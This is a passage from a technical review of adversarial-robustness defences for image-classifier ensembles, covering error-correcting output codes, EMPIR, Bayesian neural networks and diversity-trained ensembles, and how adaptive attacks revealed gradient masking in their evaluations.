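Their decoder works with continuous values. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve, squeezes each raw output $z_n$ into the range from −1 to 1. The decoder then multiplies the result entry by entry with each codeword $C_k$, adds up the products, and turns the sums into probabilities:

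$$p_k = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\; 0)}{\sum_i \max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_i,\; 0)}$$

For example, a four-entry code might assign (+1, +1, +1, +1) to cat, (+1, −1, +1, −1) to dog and (+1, +1, −1, −1) to truck. If all four outputs are close to +1, cat scores 4 and the others score 0, so cat gets all the probability. If an attacker flips the last output, each class scores 2 and gets a probability of one third. Verma and Swami consider this uncertainty a benefit, because softmax is confident almost everywhere and an attacker can easily push it from one confident answer to another.

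The 32-entry ensemble was 57.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.031. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 47.0% accurate, despite having about 17 times as many parameters. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and the published meta-review called the results very promising.

The Carlini-Wagner results are poor evidence that the codes are robust, and they should have prompted more doubt. The attack failed on every MNIST image against the 32-entry code, but it also left an undefended network with 54% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's own version had succeeded every time against ordinary MNIST networks, so the weaker version was either badly tuned or limited to small distortions.

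### Where the gradient disappeared

In the released code, Tramèr and colleagues found a long chain of operations between the networks' raw outputs and the loss that PGD was trying to raise:

1. An S-shaped function squeezes each raw output.
2. The decoder compares the results with the codewords.
3. A logarithm turns the resulting values into something like logits.
4. A softmax turns these back into probabilities.
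5. The cross-entropy loss takes another logarithm.

In exact arithmetic, steps 3 and 4 cancel because the softmax undoes the logarithm. The problem is rounding. At a raw output of 10, tanh differs from 1 by about $4 \times 10^{-9}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. The computed slope, $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, is then exactly zero, and no later step in the chain can restore it.

The choice of code adds to the problem. Verma and Swami wanted orthogonal codewords so that a perfect match would give the matching class a probability of 1 and every other class exactly 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the program has to alter the value, and the loss then no longer contains usable information about how close the image is to another codeword.

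Tramèr and colleagues removed the S-shaped function and the logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to below 20%. Because they changed the layers and the loss together, it is unclear how much each contributed. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, and counted an attack as successful if any of its 100 steps fooled the ensemble, rather than checking only the last step. These changes reduced accuracy to below 5%.

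Removing the S-shaped function changes the classifier, much as averaging logits does, so the attacker has to test the resulting images on the original defence.

### What the accuracy curve could show

Verma and Swami had considered whether their ensembles masked gradients and argued that they did not. They noted that the ensembles use only standard components and that accuracy on MNIST drops sharply once ε reaches about 0.5. At that bound, an attacker can turn any digit into a plain grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5, so a sound attack should succeed. They called the drop "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness.

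Tramèr and colleagues correctly drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy at ε = 0.5 was still nearly 40%. At that bound, an attacker can replace every image with the same grey square without using a gradient. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which is correct for only about one MNIST digit in ten, so accuracy would fall to about 10%. At least about 30 points of the reported accuracy must therefore be due to masking. The curve came from only 200 images, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

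Even an accuracy curve that fell to zero would not have ruled out masking. It would pass one of the 2018 tests for masking, but that shows only that the attack works at large bounds. Pang and colleagues could make ADP misclassify nearly every image with perturbations much larger than in their main tests, and its accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 48.4% at ε = 0.01 to 30.4% at ε = 0.02. Yet its true robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 was zero or close to it. The argument from standard components is also weak, since tanh and softmax are both standard and both saturate.

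### A separate network for every bit

Tramèr and colleagues claimed only that nobody had tested these defences well enough, not that the ideas behind them were worthless. Philippon and Gagné (2023) revisited the codes in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They dropped the extra logarithm and trained a fully separate network for each entry of the codeword. They compared these ensembles with versions whose networks shared their early layers in groups of four, and with ordinary ensembles that sum softmax probabilities.

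Their results also separate the effects of several changes that Tramèr and colleagues had made at once. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 under 200 steps of PGD. "Best image" means the attack keeps the last image that fooled the ensemble, even if a later step produced one that didn't. "Layer removed" means the attack bypasses tanh in the codes, or the members' softmax in the ordinary ensembles.

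| Attack | 6 ordinary networks | 16 ordinary networks | 16-entry code, shared layers | 16-entry code, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, final image | 0.5% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 41.1% |
| Cross-entropy, best image | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| Cross-entropy, best image, layer removed | 21.8% | 61.3% | 12.1% | 27.7% |
| Margin loss, best image | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 26.6% |
| Margin loss, best image, layer removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 27.5% |

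For the code with separate networks, keeping successful images alone lowered accuracy by almost 15 points. Accuracy then stayed between 26% and 28% regardless of the attack's loss and whether or not it included the tanh, so saturation is unlikely to explain the remaining accuracy. The training loss may have helped prevent saturation, since it stops decreasing once an output exceeds 1 in the right direction and so doesn't push outputs to extremes.

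The 26.4% is still only an upper bound. All the attacks were untargeted, and targeting each class separately was one of the changes that had lowered the original codes' accuracy from below 20% to below 5%. Philippon and Gagné also found that accuracy falls to about zero at ε = 0.08 and concluded that masking had at most a very limited effect. The ADP results show why that check is weaker evidence than the agreement between different attacks.

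Adversarial training helped further. Accuracy under attack was 41.6% when each network trained on adversarial examples computed for it alone, and 34.2% when all the networks trained on examples computed for the whole ensemble. An attacker needs to fool only some of the networks, so the others learn little from examples computed for the ensemble.

With every softmax in place, PGD reduced the ordinary ensembles' accuracy to 0.5% and 0.4%, so averaging probabilities gave them no visible protection. Bypassing the softmax while keeping the cross-entropy loss made the attack much less effective, and more so with sixteen networks than with six. This is probably because the members' logits then add up. If each of sixteen members has a logit lead of 3, their sum has a lead of 48, which saturates the softmax inside the cross-entropy loss. Switching to the margin loss, which has no softmax, reduced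 accuracy to zero. An evaluator who removes a softmax but keeps cross-entropy can therefore introduce gradient masking that the original ensemble did not have.

### A vote among networks of different precision

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combined ordinary networks with quantised ones, which store their weights and intermediate values in only a few bits. Earlier studies had found quantised networks harder to attack but less accurate. For CIFAR-10, EMPIR used one ordinary network, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit intermediate values, and one with 2 bits for both. The label came from a majority vote. Sen and colleagues found that averaging probabilities resisted attacks better than voting in ensembles of two, but worse in larger ones.

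A vote has no useful gradient, so for their tests they constructed one by averaging, at each step, the gradients of only those members that had voted for the winning class. Later steps may therefore undo the progress already made on fooled members, which is also the weakness of dropping fooled members from a summed margin loss.

On CIFAR-10, EMPIR's headline result was an average accuracy of 26.78% over four attacks, compared with 11.58% for an ordinary network. But an attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the average is a poor measure of robustness. Under PGD, the most effective of the four against EMPIR, EMPIR's accuracy was 13.55% and the ordinary network's was 10.69%, a gain of less than three percentage points. Much of EMPIR's average came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ran for only 50 iterations and left EMPIR with 48.51% accuracy.

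Tramèr and colleagues first looked for masking in the quantised layers, since rounding has no useful gradient either. The released code already replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so they examined the vote next. They averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The original 13.55% was for ε = 0.1, which allows every perturbation that 0.031 does. EMPIR's true accuracy at ε = 0.1 therefore can't be above 1.5%, and at least 12 of the original 13.55 points did not reflect robustness.

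The average is not an exact substitute for the vote. If three members give the true class probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 1 in a two-class problem, the vote is wrong but the average, 0.63, favors the true class. If they give 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the vote is right but the average, 0.4, favors the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this mismatch and planned to build a better loss if the simple one failed, but never needed to. Averaging gave their attack a smooth gradient, which the vote lacked, although averaging can also hide a vulnerable member from an attacker.

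### Matching the repair to the fault

The attacks that broke these defences are not interchangeable. Running PGD for 250 steps broke most of ADP, but extra steps don't help with a pixel whose gradient has rounded to zero, as could happen with the codes. Bypassing the softmax would probably have done little to improve the original attack on ADP, because its steps were too small to cover the allowed range. Attacking a smooth average broke EMPIR, but ADP already uses that average as its deployed rule.

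Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defence. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply to the researchers' first message.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, partly disagreed. Their program searches over the kinds of change that worked here, including attack settings, loss functions, smooth replacements and the removal of layers. They compared it with AutoAttack, a standard fixed set of four attacks, on 24 models. For ten models, it lowered robust accuracy by at least 3 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and in one case by over 50. On a network with an added output layer that distorted the gradient, accuracy was 15.27% under AutoAttack and 5.24% under the search, mainly because the search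 removed that layer. On five of the strongest adversarially trained models, the two methods gave results within 0.1 points of each other, as expected if those models are truly robust.

The search may miss some effective attacks on ensembles. It decides which layers to remove by testing each removal with a cross-entropy attack, and only afterwards tries other losses, so it could discard a removal that helps only when combined with a different loss. With the softmax removed, Philippon and Gagné's sixteen ordinary networks looked far more robust under cross-entropy, but they lost all their remaining accuracy under the margin loss. Yao and colleagues claim to have automated only part of the work, and leave inventing new kinds of attack to people.

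## The claim that Bayesian averaging cancels gradients (2020–2024)

ADP, the output codes and EMPIR were designed to remove adversarial examples, not to hide gradients. Another line of work argued that Bayesian neural networks, which are one kind of probability-output ensemble, should have almost no loss gradient for an attacker to follow, and treated this as a form of robustness.

An ordinary network has a single set of weights $w$. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over all possible weights. The designer starts with a prior $p(w)$, often a broad Gaussian, and updates it on the training data $D$ with Bayes' rule:

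$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

The result, called the posterior, favours weights that fit the data well. To classify an image, the program draws several sets of weights from the posterior, runs each as a separate network and averages their probabilities. This is ordinary probability averaging with each draw as a member, so a saturated softmax or a fooled member can weaken an attack here too.

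Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples whose distribution approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough, but it is too slow for large networks. Variational inference (VI) fits a simpler distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and samples from that.

### Why the gradients should cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, base their argument on the data manifold, the set of all inputs that the data source can produce. For images, it is probably a thin sheet in the space of possible pixel values. If a camera produces two-pixel images whose pixels are always equally bright, for example, the manifold is the line $x_1 = x_2$. Moving along the line changes the brightness of both pixels together. Moving perpendicular to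 it brightens one pixel and darkens the other, which gives an image that never occurs in the data.

The theorem assumes unlimited training data, a network wide enough to represent any function, training that has fully converged, a manifold that is smooth almost everywhere, a prior that doesn't favour any of the functions that fit, and draws from the true posterior. Under these conditions, at almost every point of the manifold,

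$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\left[\nabla_x L(x, w)\right] = 0$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly, so its loss is zero all along the manifold. The loss doesn't change in those directions, and any gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold.
2. Take a network with perpendicular gradient $v$ at some image. Add a function that is zero on the manifold but tilts the output on either side of it, chosen so that the gradient becomes $-v$. A wide enough network can represent the sum, so there are other weights $w'$ with the same predictions on the manifold and the opposite gradient.
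3. The two networks fit the data equally well and the prior doesn't prefer either, so they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

In the toy example, the training images can't determine whether a network's loss rises when the first pixel brightens and the second darkens, or when the first darkens and the second brightens. The posterior should therefore contain both kinds of network in equal proportions.

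Besides a partner for each network, step 3 needs all the networks with gradient $v$ to have the same total posterior probability as all those with gradient $-v$. The same six researchers acknowledge this in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), where they call the 2020 result a conjecture and prove a version of it another way. An infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average has a known formula. The researchers use that formula to show that the perpendicular gradient of the network's output averages to zero for any amount of training data. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that the data lie in a flat subspace, like the line in the toy example. They expect the cancellation to hold only approximately for curved manifolds.

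The 2020 version has another problem. Cross-entropy can't be negative, so if a smooth network has exactly zero loss at an image, the loss is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Each network's gradient is then zero before any averaging, which is the limiting case of saturation, and step 2 has no gradient to reverse. The follow-up's theorems avoid this problem because they concern the output, not the loss.

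### What a zero gradient leaves open

Carbone and colleagues describe Bayesian networks in this limit as "provably immune to gradient-based adversarial attacks". This is a narrower property than robustness. The theorem covers only points on the manifold, not the altered images around them, so adversarial examples could still exist near an image where the gradient vanishes. If they do, the ensemble is masking its gradients.

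Suppose that, in the two-pixel example, an attacker brightens one pixel by $t$ and darkens the other by the same amount. An ensemble of two networks could respond in either of these ways:

| | Leads of the two networks | Slopes at $t = 0$ | Leads at $t = 0.1$ | Ensemble at $t = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | $3 \pm 100t$ | 100 and −100 | 13 and −7 | right |
| Ensemble B | $3 \pm 20t - 1000t^2$ | 20 and −20 | −5 and −9 | wrong |

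The slopes cancel at the original image in both ensembles. In ensemble A the cancellation reflects real robustness, because the averaged probability of the true class never falls below one half, however large $t$ becomes. Ensemble B has adversarial examples on both sides of the line, but the zero gradient would stop only an attack that starts exactly at the original image. PGD starts from a random point, and at $t = 0.01$ the slopes are already 0 and −40, so the attack moves away from the line and towards the wrong label.

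The follow-up's formula implies real robustness in one special case. If the Gaussian process measures the similarity of two images only by their dot product, moving an image perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change the average output. Moving it along the subspace can still change the label.

Both papers point out that a finite network's average gradient won't be exactly zero, and that the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Even a tiny gradient could therefore produce effective attacks if its signs are still meaningful. Bortolussi and colleagues conclude that cancellation in the limit doesn't directly imply robustness for finite networks.

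The number of draws determines whether an attacker can recover those signs. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the gradients of individual networks vary even when their mean is zero. Suppose the slopes for one pixel have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 draws then has a random error of about 0.1, ten times the mean, and the attacker needs about 10,000 draws to reduce the error to 0.01. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* similarly links robustness to gradients with a small mean and a high variance. Sampling error is no longer an obstacle if the defender keeps a fixed set of draws, because a white-box attacker can differentiate through the same networks that assign the label.

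### The first experiments

Carbone and colleagues measured gradients on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST. The gradients of single networks were far from zero, but their average shrank as more networks were drawn from the posterior and was close to zero after about 100 draws. It shrank faster for HMC than for VI, which they expected because HMC approximates the posterior more accurately.

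They then attacked 500 images per dataset at ε = 0.1, using 250 draws to compute each gradient. PGD ran for 15 steps. For comparison, a random attack moved every pixel up or down by ε without using a gradient. The table shows the accuracy after each attack.

| Dataset and method | Random attack | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
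| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that vanishing gradients make gradient attacks ineffective, which is a fair reading. It is also one of the warning signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed two years earlier. Another is PGD doing less damage than the one-step attack, which happened in three rows. For HMC on MNIST, the random attack left 85.0% accuracy, so robust accuracy can't be higher than that, and the 97.0% overstates it by at least 12 points.

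In a larger experiment with more than 1,000 networks, the more accurate HMC-trained networks were also less affected by the one-step attack, whereas accurate ordinary networks tended to be more fragile. VI didn't show the same pattern. The HMC trend fits the theorem, but it could also come from saturation if the networks that fit the data better had larger logits.

Other tests of Bayesian networks had already given reasons for caution. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, re-examined a defence that trains a Bayesian network on adversarial examples. He used an attack that accounts for the network's randomness and retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network used for comparison. The Bayesian network was then not significantly more robust, and it was weaker against large perturbations. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian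 Neural Networks*, noted that attackers had succeeded by estimating the gradient from several draws, but that defenders need a lot of computation to evaluate many models this way.

Papers still reported that Bayesian networks were robust. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found them significantly more robust, but to adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network. This result measures how well those examples transfer and provides little evidence of robustness to a direct attack.

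### Softmax applied twice

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code behind several of these claims. They found three problems with the attack in Carbone and colleagues' code: it applied softmax twice, averaged gradients over the members, and had numerical errors caused by very large logits.

The first mistake is easy to make because standard attack software is designed to take logits and applies its own softmax to the probabilities that a Bayesian network returns. Feng and colleagues found the same error in all the earlier work they examined.

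With ten classes, a network that is certain of the right answer should have a loss of 0. A second softmax reduces its probability for that class to $e/(e+9) = 0.232$, which raises the loss to 1.46. If the network is certain of a wrong answer, the loss should be very large but is only 2.46, just 1 more than when it is certain of the right answer.

The effect on the gradient is easiest to see in a single network with two classes. The slopes below are magnitudes per unit of the true class's lead.

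| Lead | Loss, one softmax | Slope | Loss, two softmaxes | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.313 | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.317 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 1.303 | 0.010 |
| −20 | 20 | 1 | 1.313 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |

When the network is certain and right, both losses are nearly flat, and the second softmax only halves the slope. The difference is much larger when the network is wrong, because ordinary cross-entropy then has a slope close to 1, while the loss with two softmaxes becomes flat again.

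Feng and colleagues say that the extra softmax weakens the attack. The flattening alone can't fully explain this for PGD, because with two classes and exact arithmetic, PGD takes the same steps with or without the extra softmax. The extra softmax matters when the computer rounds a tiny gradient to zero, when there are more than two classes, or when the attack adds up gradients from several ensemble members. Feng and colleagues corrected all three problems together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

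### The loss of the average and the average loss

The second problem concerns the order of two operations. An attacker can average the members' probabilities and compute one loss from the result, or compute a loss for each member and average those. Carbone and colleagues did the latter, which is also the version that their theorem describes. Cross-entropy is convex, so the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average:

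$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_y^{(m)}\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} -\log p_y^{(m)}$$

An attack can therefore raise the average loss on the right-hand side without making the ensemble misclassify the input. With leads of 20, 20 and −10, the average loss is 3.33 but the loss of the average is only 0.405. Lowering the third lead to −30 raises the average loss to 10 but leaves the loss of the average at 0.405, because the other two members still determine the label.

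Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction. This follows the classifier's decision rule, but it only reduces the imbalance between members, and a fooled member can still dominate the gradient. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that this attack will do better on every image. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* notes that if the loss is linear in the ensemble's output, such as the margin between two fixed classes, it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after computing the loss.

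The correction for the third problem also reduces the imbalance. The networks had such large logits that the computed gradient was exactly zero for a large fraction of the images. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. Carlini and Wagner had attacked defensive distillation in much the same way, dividing the distilled network's logits by the temperature.

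Dividing by 100 turns leads of 20, 20 and −10 into 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. The factor $p_m(1-p_m)$ is then between 0.247 and 0.250 for every member, so all three have nearly equal influence, much as they do when an attacker averages the logits. The rescaling keeps gradients from rounding to zero and stops fooled members from dominating the gradient, although the attack is still partly directed at members it has already fooled.

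### What the corrected attacks found

The corrected attacks removed almost all of the reported accuracy on MNIST.

| Method | One-step attack, reported | One-step attack, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| VI | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

These figures overstate the effect of the corrections because Feng and colleagues also used a stronger attack, with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of PGD instead of the ε = 0.1 and 15 steps used for the reported figures. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary undefended network keeps only about 1% accuracy under PGD. The new results show that these Bayesian networks are not robust at the usual MNIST bound of 0.3, but they don't show how robust the networks were at ε = 0.1.

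Other comparisons hold the perturbation bound fixed. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and averaged gradients in the code for another Bayesian defence. With those errors, an HMC network kept 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1, and they put its accuracy without the errors at around 6%. They also re-examined a Bayesian network with an added regularisation term, whose original evaluation had computed each gradient from a single random draw. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, correcting the attacks reduced accuracy from 25.30% to 8.63% under the one-step attack and from 3.64% to 0.04% under PGD.

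Feng and colleagues also trained new networks with HMC, two kinds of variational inference, and dropout, which switches off random units on each run. They attacked these networks with 40 steps of PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction, using ten draws per step.

| Dataset and bound | Bayesian networks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, small convolutional network | 0.52–0.64% | 1.10% |
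| FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1, small convolutional network | 5.37–6.73% | 8.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, ResNet-18 | 4.23–5.25% | 4.74% |

The Bayesian networks had no meaningful advantage on any of the datasets. HMC appears only in the first two rows, with a network of about 100,000 parameters, because running it on larger networks would have needed a supercomputer. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks would be more robust.

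Smith and Gal claimed in 2018 that a dropout network's uncertainty could reveal adversarial examples of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found several errors in that evaluation, including the double softmax, and once they corrected these, the detector did no better than chance. But the gradient of the average still became small during a 40-step attack. To get around this, they switched dropout off, attacked the resulting single network, and used the altered images as the starting point for an attack on the Bayesian network's uncertainty. This reduced accuracy to 2%.

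### What remains of the claim

Feng and colleagues accept the theorem's analysis of the infinite limit but dispute the experiments, and they don't think the analysis supports the robustness reported for real networks. The theorem can be correct even if those networks have many adversarial examples, because it is about the average gradient at unaltered images.

Bortolussi and colleagues still report an advantage at the smaller MNIST bound of ε = 0.1. Under PGD, their HMC network kept 86.4% accuracy and their VI network 50.8%, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary network. Part of this advantage may be real, because a network can resist small changes and fail under larger ones. But their attack averages gradients over the draws, so the Bayesian figures may be too high. In tests at small bounds, Feng and colleagues found that robust accuracy depended heavily on random seeds and training settings,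 and that Bayesian networks had no marked advantage.

Bortolussi and colleagues also ran ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network, and found it less effective against Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones. This doesn't rule out masking by saturation, because ZOO needs the output to change measurably when a pixel changes, and a saturated output may not change enough to measure.

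A loss based on logits does not always solve the problem. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer found that such a loss helped against a mixture model but not against a Bayesian network with the same architecture and training settings. The attacks took a single step and used 100 draws for each gradient. The mixture also averages probabilities over random weights, but its training fits the averaged prediction to the data instead of approximating a posterior.

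Däubener and Fischer argue that computing the Bayesian network's gradient through the logits distorts it. But the mixture also puts its outputs through a softmax, so this can't be the whole reason. Another reason may be that the mixture's members differ more. The standard deviation of their probability for the correct class was 0.047, compared with 0.019 for the Bayesian network. Averaging logits changes the attack most when some members are much more certain than others, so it should help an attack on the mixture more. Nobody has tested this explanation.

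Later work has moved towards building robustness into the posterior. Feng and colleagues had called for versions of adversarial training that are consistent with Bayesian inference. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes the attacker in the model and fits the posterior to randomly perturbed inputs. On the attacking side, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) estimates the gradient of the attacker's objective from samples drawn from the model, and tests this on linear regression and a Bayesian neural network.

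## Comparing probability averaging, voting and logit averaging (2020–2022)

Carbone and colleagues expected the gradients of Bayesian networks to cancel without any special training. Three other defences train ensemble members to have different weaknesses, in the hope that a change that fools one member will not affect the others. All three average probabilities, so an attack on them can fail either because they are robust or because the softmax is saturated. In 2022, researchers tested an attack called MORA on the same trained networks under probability averaging, voting and logit averaging, which made these two explanations easier to separate.

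### Gradients that point apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compared the directions in which small changes to an image raise each member's loss. They measured agreement by the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is a smooth stand-in for the largest similarity between any two members:

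$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\right)$$

Training minimises the average of the members' cross-entropy losses plus half of this term.

The tests used only transfer attacks, computed on a separately trained ensemble. With five ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, accuracy under the most effective of five attacks rose from 8.6% to 50.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. These results don't measure the ensemble's accuracy against an attacker who has its weights.

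Such an attacker could run into gradient masking, because opposite gradients of equal size cancel in an average, as in the Bayesian argument. Gradients at right angles don't cancel, but they still hinder the attacker. With eight members that have equally large gradients at right angles to each other, a small step along the average gradient raises every member's loss, but only about 35% as fast as a step of the same length aimed at that member alone.

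### Training members on each other's weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, worked with altered images instead of gradient directions. After ordinary training, they repeated these steps:

1. Pick a training image, say of a dog, and an unrelated source image, say of a cat.
2. For each member, alter the cat image within a bound until one of that member's hidden layers responds almost as it does to the dog. The image still looks like a cat, but this member tends to label it a dog.
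3. Train all the other members to label the altered image a cat.

DVERGE trains each member of an ensemble to resist attacks on the other members, whereas standard adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks on itself. A DVERGE member can therefore keep its own weaknesses as long as the others don't share them. In ensembles of three at ε = 0.03, 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP, which diversifies the members' probabilities for wrong classes.

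The gain under white-box attack was smaller. An eight-member DVERGE ensemble had 56.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 0.01, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary ensemble, but only 10.7% at ε = 0.03. Yang and colleagues describe the white-box robustness as still quite low. To check that their attack had converged, they increased it from 50 to 1,000 steps, which lowered the accuracy of a three-member ensemble only from 42.7% to 41.5%. The later MORA attack reduced the accuracy of a three-member DVERGE ensemble to about 25%, which shows that an attack can be weak even when it has converged.

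### Adding smoothness

*TRS* (2021) explains why separating the gradients may not be enough. Members can have gradients at right angles at an image and still share adversarial examples nearby, because gradients change from point to point. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that a targeted attack on one of two networks also fools the other:

$$\frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

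ε bounds the L2 distance, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either network has for the target class. $B$ bounds the size of the gradients, $S$ is their largest cosine similarity at any image, and β bounds how fast the gradients can change. The limit holds only while the denominator is positive.

Lowering $S$ from 1 to 0 reduces the bracket by about 15%, from 2 to 1.71. Halving $B$ halves the whole term, so by this formula making the gradients smaller matters more than separating their directions. The training loss therefore penalises both the absolute cosine similarity and the largest gradients near each training image. It uses the absolute value to favour gradients at right angles, since opposite gradients would make the members' predictions conflict.

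The experiments agree with the theory. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, an ensemble trained only to separate its gradients had 0.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, and the full method had 50.5%. Under a one-step attack at ε = 0.02, the ensemble trained only to separate its gradients did better, with 56.1% against 44.2%. The theorem, however, covers only attacks that transfer from one network to another. *LOTOS* (2024) continues this line of defences by making members differ layer by layer.

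### Attacks on votes before 2022

Since a vote has no usable gradient, attackers commonly used the sum of the members' logits instead. Devvrit and colleagues proposed three alternatives, each of which works with many existing attacks:

- At each step, attack only the member that is least certain among those still giving the right label.
- Add up the members' margin losses and lower the total.
- Attack every possible majority separately, such as each pair in a vote of three.

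They tested a vote among three networks, each adversarially trained by a different method. At ε = 0.03, accuracy was 65.22% when AutoAttack's two gradient-based attacks targeted the summed logits, but 57.32% when they targeted the least certain of the networks that classified the input correctly. For three networks trained by the same method, the figures were 58.85% and 54.9%. Attacking the summed logits therefore overstated robustness more when the networks differed more.

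Attacking the least certain correct member wastes no steps on members that are already wrong, unlike the largest-loss attack in *Strength in Numbers*. But it optimizes only the next step, so lowering one member's certainty may raise another's.

The voting ensemble's accuracy under attack was 57.32%, about 2.5 points higher than its best member's. Its accuracy was higher still, at 62.57%, under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, so this test showed no sign of gradient masking either.

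### How MORA weights the members

According to Yu and colleagues, robustness can be overestimated because the softmax inside each member can hide that member's gradient, and because members trained to differ can pull an attack in conflicting directions. They also found that attacks often succeed while most members still classify the input correctly. In an ensemble of eight, fooling three members was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two was often enough when it averaged logits. An attack that tries to fool every member may therefore be solving a harder problem than necessary.

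MORA gives each member a weight that reflects how much attacking it would move the ensemble. Let $k_m$ be member $m$'s logit for the true class $y$ minus its largest other logit, which belongs to class $o$. For probability averaging and voting, the weight is

$$\lambda_m = \mathbb{1}[k_m > 0]\,\frac{1}{\tau M}\,s_o\,(1+s_y-s_o), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z^{(m)}/\tau\right)$$

The first factor drops any member that is already wrong. At temperature τ = 1, the rest is the rate at which the averaged probabilities move towards class $o$ as the member's logit for $o$ rises. For logit averaging, this rate is the same for every member, so only the first factor matters.

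With two classes and τ = 1, the weight is proportional to $p_m(1-p_m)$, the same factor that lets a fooled member dominate an ordinary attack. Dropping fooled members removes the worst imbalance, and a higher temperature makes the remaining members' weights more equal. Yu and colleagues used τ = 5 for probability averaging and τ = 10 for voting. The table shows each member's share of the influence for leads of 20, 10 and −10.

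| Member's lead | Cross-entropy of averaged probabilities | MORA weights, τ = 1 | MORA weights, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.005% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.995% | 86% |
| −10 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The attacker needs to fool only one more member, and the natural choice is the one with a lead of 10. Ordinary cross-entropy gives that member the same influence as the one already fooled. MORA concentrates on it and, at τ = 5, still gives some weight to the most certain member.

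The attack then combines the weighted logits with the ensemble's own output $u$, which is $\bar p$ when the ensemble averages probabilities:

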